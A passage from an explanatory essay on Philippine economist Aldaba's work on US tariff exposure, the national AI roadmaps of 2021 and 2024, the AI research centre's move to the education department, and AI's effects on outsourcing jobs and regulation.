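The United States imported about $14.6 billion in goods from the Philippines in 2024, and a third of them, mainly electronics, were exempt. A 17% tariff on the other $9.74 billion would cost $1.66 billion, or 11% of the value of all these imports, if buyers kept ordering the same goods. The Philippines had a risk score of 2.2, which counts as moderate, compared with 3.4 for Vietnam and 3.0 for Thailand.

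The index is less reliable than its decimal scores make it look. Malaysia scored worse than Indonesia, at 2.8 against 2.2, even though it had a lower tariff, a smaller tariff bill and far more exempt goods. Elsewhere in the paper, Aldaba describes Indonesia as the more vulnerable of the two. Malaysia's worse score must come from its slightly greater dependence on the American market and from her judgement of which goods are strategic. The paper does not give the scores on each measure, so readers cannot check how much that judgement affected the result.

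Aldaba saw an opportunity in the Philippine rate, the lowest of the five, because companies leaving China might prefer a country with cheaper access to American buyers. But Washington had already suspended the country rates on 9 April in favour of a temporary 10% for most countries. In August it set the Philippine rate at 19%, the same as for Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand and one point below Vietnam's. Manila Bulletin's *Stronger local industries needed to protect Philippines from 'inferior' Trump tariff deal* (2025) reported that two PIDS economists responded by calling for more competitive domestic industries. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency-powers law behind these tariffs did not authorize them.

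Aldaba's main recommendations did not depend on the 17%. In an article for Action for Economic Reforms, she argued that a country's capacity to adapt its trade and production matters more. In her paper, she calls for subsidies tied to performance, a move from assembling electronics to designing chips, and anti-dumping and safeguard duties against a surge of diverted Chinese goods. Her own research had shown that Philippine cement producers used such duties to keep out competition, so their effect would depend largely on who decided when to apply them.

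She proposed a Trade-Industrial Transformation Council to bring together trade defence, industrial upgrading and investment promotion, and to work with the board that oversees tax incentives. The proposal addresses the fragmentation that Balaoing describes, but the Tatak Pinoy Council was already responsible for much of this work. The paper does not explain how the two councils would divide the work, or why the second would have more power over other agencies than the first.

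## The national AI roadmaps, the research centre and Aldaba's views on AI

The DTI launched the country's first AI roadmap on 5 May 2021 as part of i3S, its innovation strategy. The plan applied the policies Aldaba usually proposed (research, training, and links between universities and firms) to AI. It also relied on many separate agencies, which Balaoing later identified as a reason the wider strategy failed.

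### The 2021 roadmap

DTI's *National AI Strategy Roadmap* (2021) groups 42 tasks under seven "strategic imperatives" and four dimensions. It also sorts the imperatives under two pillars borrowed from the Global AI Index, a ranking of countries. The pillars are implementation (using AI in business, government and communities) and innovation (advancing the technology itself). The agencies in this table come from Aldaba's *The National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategy for the Philippines*, an undated slide deck.

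| Dimension | Imperative | Government agencies responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Digitization and infrastructure | Build a robust network | ICT, trade, interior, higher education, science |
| Digitization and infrastructure | Improve access to data and its use | ICT, trade, higher education, science |
| Research and development | Master AI and push its boundaries | Higher education, science |
| Research and development | Accelerate innovation with AI | ICT, trade, higher education, science, labour |
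| Workforce development | Transform education and nurture AI talent | Trade, science |
| Workforce development | Upskill and reskill workers | ICT, trade, higher education, basic education, technical training, science, labour, economic planning |
| Regulation | Build an AI ecosystem "conscience" | ICT, trade, labour, science, competition |

The science department is involved in all seven imperatives and the DTI in six. The roadmap assigns 11 of the first 21 tasks to the DTI, always jointly with another agency. The first five tasks concern internet access. In October 2020 Philippine fixed broadband averaged 27 megabits per second, compared with 88 worldwide. Later tasks include opening up public data, building a national data centre, giving researchers and small firms cheap computing through a "research cloud", and funding AI research.

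The proposed research projects, which came out of discussions with more than 30 industry executives and founders, include detecting crop diseases, predicting when factory machines will fail, and lending sensors to small manufacturers that cannot afford them. The Philippines was starting from very little investment in AI, less than one US cent per person in 2019, compared with 37 cents in Thailand.

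The roadmap covers only narrow AI, meaning systems that do a limited set of tasks, such as filtering spam. It describes artificial general intelligence, which could learn any intellectual task a person can, as hypothetical. That scope was reasonable for a plan aimed at farms and factories, but it quickly became outdated once general-purpose chatbots appeared.

Much of the roadmap came from Christopher Monterola and Erika Legara, data scientists at the Asian Institute of Management, a business school in Metro Manila. In the launch speech it published, DTI thanked them for the research and for helping to put together the roadmap's pillars, dimensions, imperatives and tasks. The roadmap praises the institute's master's programme in data science as something the government could support, so their employer stood to gain from the plan.

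According to the Asian Development Bank, Aldaba initiated the roadmap, led the group that produced it and argued for it in public. There is no evidence that she drafted the text.

### The case for a national centre

The roadmap's main institutional proposal was the National Center for AI Research (N-CAIR). It would employ full-time scientists and engineers, advise companies and government agencies, and house the data centre and research cloud. Small firms could use its staff and equipment instead of setting up their own laboratories. Monterola said private companies would run it, as Jenina Ibañez (2021) reported in BusinessWorld. In its first three to five years, it would focus on farming and aquaculture, transport, manufacturing, health care and disaster management.

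In the launch announcement from DTI (2021), Aldaba gave three reasons for building the centre. She said it would help attract companies such as Google, Facebook and Amazon to do AI research in the Philippines, give workers the skills to find good jobs, and help Filipino AI products reach foreign markets. Attracting foreign companies could make it harder for local firms to hire. The roadmap lists a shortage of data specialists among the barriers to adopting AI, and a foreign laboratory would compete with local firms for those few people until universities trained more.

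Two and a half years later, the centre was still only a recommendation. According to Manila Bulletin's *DTI to plug gaps in AI usage in PH* (2023), Aldaba was by then calling it a public-private partnership, and its proposed fields had grown to include outsourcing and cybersecurity.

### The second roadmap

The department launched NAISR 2.0 and a Center for AI Research (CAIR) on 3 July 2024. DTI (2024) presented the new roadmap as an update to cover generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, and to put more emphasis on ethics and governance. The seven imperatives stayed almost the same.

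The OECD's policy database describes the other changes in its entry *National AI Strategy Roadmap 2.0 (NAISR 2.0)* (2026). The number of tasks fell from 42 to 30, the "Regulation" dimension became "AI Governance and Ethics", and a new objective covers responsible governance. The roadmap also proposes a committee of ethics experts to oversee the use of AI, ensure compliance and advise on regulation. The committee would need legal powers to force companies to comply, and a roadmap cannot grant those powers.

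NAISR 2.0 also aims to raise research spending from 0.30% of GDP to 1%, the level UNESCO recommends, though the DTI's announcement gives no deadline. The 2021 roadmap had used 2% as its benchmark. The DTI could do little alone to raise spending, because the 0.30% includes research by companies and universities as well as government, and Congress approves the public budget.

### From the trade department to the schools

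The centre opened in 2024 as a small team under the DTI, led by Legara. It was considering using Amazon's AI tools in health care and then agriculture, and was in talks with Singapore's national AI programme, AI Singapore, about research for industry. Trade Secretary Pascual wanted the centre to earn its own revenue eventually, but he left office four weeks after the launch.

Less than eight months after its launch, the centre had moved to the Department of Education. DepEd (2025) announced on 20 February 2025 that the renamed Education Center for AI Research (E-CAIR) would "sustain, deepen, and expand" CAIR's mission. Chi reported in *'This is the future'* that Education Secretary Sonny Angara said of the centre, "it seems like it's no longer a priority under the current administration". Ferdinand Marcos Jr. was president when the centre opened and when it moved, so Angara may have meant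 the DTI's new leadership. Legara, who stayed on as head, thanked Angara for "adopting" the centre.

The move narrowed the centre's work more than it narrowed its stated aims. In June 2025 its deputy chief, Sebastian Ibañez (2025), still described its mission as making industry more competitive and its vision as attracting multinational companies, but all seven projects he listed in *Transforming the Philippine Education Landscape through AI and Data Science* were for schools.

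By April 2025, the Department of Science and Technology (DOST) had proposed a separate national AI strategy, according to its information institute (DOST-STII, 2025). On 26 February 2026 it launched the National Artificial Intelligence Center for Research and Innovation, which brings together computing, research programmes and shared platforms. In DOST-ASTI's *DOST Marks First Year of AI Flagship Program*, the institute's director, Franz de Leon, says that earlier AI projects too often depended on temporary funding or particular teams. De Leon does not mention CAIR, but its history fits the description. The DTI in 2024 and the DOST in 2026 each called their centre the first of its kind.

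### What the centre delivered, and what it did not

E-CAIR has produced working tools for the school system. Manila Bulletin's *Inside DepEd's AI initiative* (2025) gives the department's account of the first year:

- DUNONG analyses the records and skills of would-be principals. The department estimates that it saved 5 million pesos.
- SIGLA cleans up data on pupils' health and body measurements. It cut the time a teacher spends entering this data from nearly four hours a year to less than two.
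- TALINO shows officials what facilities schools have and what they need.

These are modest administrative gains. The department also reported that 4,410 candidates passed the qualifying examination for school heads in 2025, but that number does not show whether DUNONG led to better principals.

A more ambitious tool, Sabay, uses short speech activities to identify Grade 2 pupils who may have learning or communication difficulties. It takes about 14.5 minutes per pupil, compared with up to two hours for existing methods, according to Newsbytes.PH's *DepEd to expand AI tools for early screening, dropout prevention in 2027* (2026). The department had tested Sabay in ten schools and planned to introduce it nationwide in 2027. The department also planned to extend to 300 schools a system that flags likely dropouts.

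The time comparison may overstate Sabay's advantage. According to Newsbytes.PH's *DepEd expands testing of AI screening tool for Grade 2 pupils* (2026), the app helps a teacher decide whether a child may need further assessment. The two-hour figure is for a broader assessment tool. A national rollout also depends on accuracy, since a fast screen that misses children or wrongly flags many would do little to help teachers.

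Little of this serves the purpose for which Aldaba promoted the centre in 2021. Private companies never took charge of a national centre, and its successor builds tools for schools rather than serving as a shared laboratory for industry. The roadmap also set goals of bringing in at least five major technology, farming or manufacturing companies by 2023 and lifting the country from 50th to the top 30 of the Global Innovation Index within five years. The DTI did not report progress on either goal when it announced NAISR 2.0.

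Business use of AI also remained limited. A PIDS study from December 2024, cited in Peramo's (2025) slides for the science department, put adoption at 15%, mostly in information technology and outsourcing. Those sectors were already the most digital, so the figure suggests the roadmap had not yet reached many of the farms and factories it was written for.

### Aldaba on AI and jobs

Aldaba's undated deck on the 2021 strategy opens with the fear that AI will destroy jobs. It says machines will take over many routine jobs, and it puts the number at risk at 6 million in agriculture, 3.4 million in retail and 2.4 million in manufacturing. Her answer uses three effects:

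- Displacement: machines take over tasks, and workers lose jobs.
- Innovation: new technology leads to new products, which need new skills and create new tasks.
- Income: people demand more goods, and firms hire workers to produce them.

Total employment rises only if the second and third effects outweigh the first. The deck does not estimate the size of these effects, so it shows how AI could create jobs but not that it will. Aldaba nevertheless concludes that technologies like AI are "not here to destroy jobs or replace humans". She adds that government policy should favour technologies that augment workers over those that replace them. This recommendation is more defensible because it treats the outcome as dependent on choices.

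Her figures for jobs at risk are weaker evidence of future job losses than they seem. The roadmap takes them from McKinsey, which estimated how much of employees' work machines could do and converted that into an equivalent number of jobs. If a machine can do half of each of two people's work, that counts as one job, though both people might keep working. McKinsey also estimated only what was technically possible, and the roadmap notes that automation depends on having machinery and sensors, which many Philippine farms lack.

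The deck's two company examples suggest different effects on workers. Union Bank kept its branches and retrained tellers as "brand ambassadors". The electronics maker Ionics invested in a factory with connected machines and "limited human intervention". Neither example includes employment figures from before and after the changes.

The department was more confident still, saying in the launch speech that AI would "create more wealth than it destroys" and that the fear of mass unemployment should be seen as an opportunity. Aldaba's own finding that some manufacturers went back to simpler work after tariff cuts gave reason for caution about such promises.

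By November 2023 Aldaba was talking about practical help for workers. The government was considering subsidies for online course fees and internet access, and tax breaks for employers that train their staff.

### The test in outsourcing

Outsourcing is the best early test of this optimism, although Aldaba does not list it among the sectors with jobs at risk. Filipinos in the industry answer calls and do office work for foreign companies, and AI systems can now do much of this work. The DTI had hoped that AI services would become the country's next big earner after outsourcing.

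The industry is still adding jobs. In The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), the economist JC Punongbayan reports that the industry employed about 1.9 million people in 2025. Contact centres and business process firms, the largest part, added roughly 60,000 workers to reach 1.68 million. In *PH contact center sector grows to 1.68 million workers despite AI expansion*, Quiambao (2026) reports that an industry association credits AI with helping to create new services and kinds of jobs. This is the innovation effect in Aldaba's deck, though the association has an interest in making this claim.

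*The Philippine Paradox* (Ammachchi, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the main industry body cut its employment projection for 2028 from 2.5 million to between 1.85 and 2.14 million. The low end would mean fewer jobs than in 2025. The high end would require growth of about 4% a year, close to the 3.7% that Punongbayan gives for 2025, so the old target may simply have been too ambitious.

Revenue is also growing faster than employment. The gap was one percentage point in 2023 and 0.6 points in 2025, and is forecast to be 1.7 points in 2026. AI could explain this by letting each worker handle more, but so could a move to more valuable services. Ammachchi cites automation and contracts that pay for results instead of hours.

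Employment totals can also hide losses. Philippine employers may put workers on "floating status", without work but still formally employed, for up to six months. Former employees accuse the call-centre company TTEC of doing this to at least 1,500 people. They say the cause was a client ending its contract, so the case is weak evidence about AI. Proposed American restrictions on offshore call centres could also hold back hiring.

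AI may affect new workers first. Punongbayan cites a study in which AI assistance raised customer support workers' productivity by 15%, with the least experienced gaining most. But he also cites American payroll data showing weaker hiring of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI. If AI takes over the simple tasks on which recruits learn, companies may keep their experienced staff and hire fewer beginners. *AI makes BPO easier, but workers fear what comes next* (Guanzon, 2026) reports that outsourcing workers in Davao have found AI useful but fear that it will replace them.

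These figures are evidence against a sudden collapse in jobs, which partly supports Aldaba's view. They do not show that AI has created more jobs than it has removed, because nobody knows how many people the industry would have hired without AI.

### Risk and regulation

Aldaba's slides from June 2025 give more space to the dangers of AI: bias and discrimination, energy use and environmental damage, job losses, misuse such as deepfakes and fraud, growing inequality, and cybersecurity weaknesses. Aldaba now presents job losses as a risk to manage and writes that many clerical roles will probably decline quickly. But Aldaba also cites an estimate that 56% of Philippine workers could use generative AI for 5 to 20% of their regular work, which suggests that many jobs would change without disappearing.

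Most of her proposals are about access to AI. The government and private companies would share the cost of powerful computers for start-ups, universities and small firms, as in India. These shared computers resemble the research cloud that the 2021 roadmap planned for N-CAIR. A national AI marketplace would offer ready-trained models, anonymized data and AI services. DOST-ASTI is already testing something similar, a repository of Filipino-built models for uses such as farming and disaster response.

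She also proposes regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under official supervision, usually with some rules relaxed. Sandboxes can show regulators how a product behaves before it reaches the whole market, but they do not protect people from products outside the scheme, so they cannot replace general rules.

One slide shows results from a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, whose leading worries included false information, manipulation of public opinion and dangerous groups using AI to make weapons such as engineered viruses. The slide also includes a Harvard Business Review list that mentions "losing human control over AI". Aldaba does not say how likely she thinks these risks are, and her own list of risks does not include loss of control.

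Aldaba's most direct call for rules concerned education and came at an Asian Development Bank forum in October 2023. *Policies needed to close digital divide* (Talavera, 2023) reports that she wanted schools and AI providers to be accountable for using AI ethically and effectively. She also called for regular audits to find and correct bias, and for informed consent from students and parents. These substantial obligations would apply directly to tools such as Sabay, which assesses young children from their speech.

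Aldaba does not seem to have made any public statement on catastrophic risk from AI or on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. She also does not seem to have said whether the Philippines should have a binding general AI law. Legislators have filed at least 50 AI-related bills and resolutions in the current Congress, according to the Inquirer's *Where does the Philippines stand on AI regulation?*, but the country still has no comprehensive AI law.
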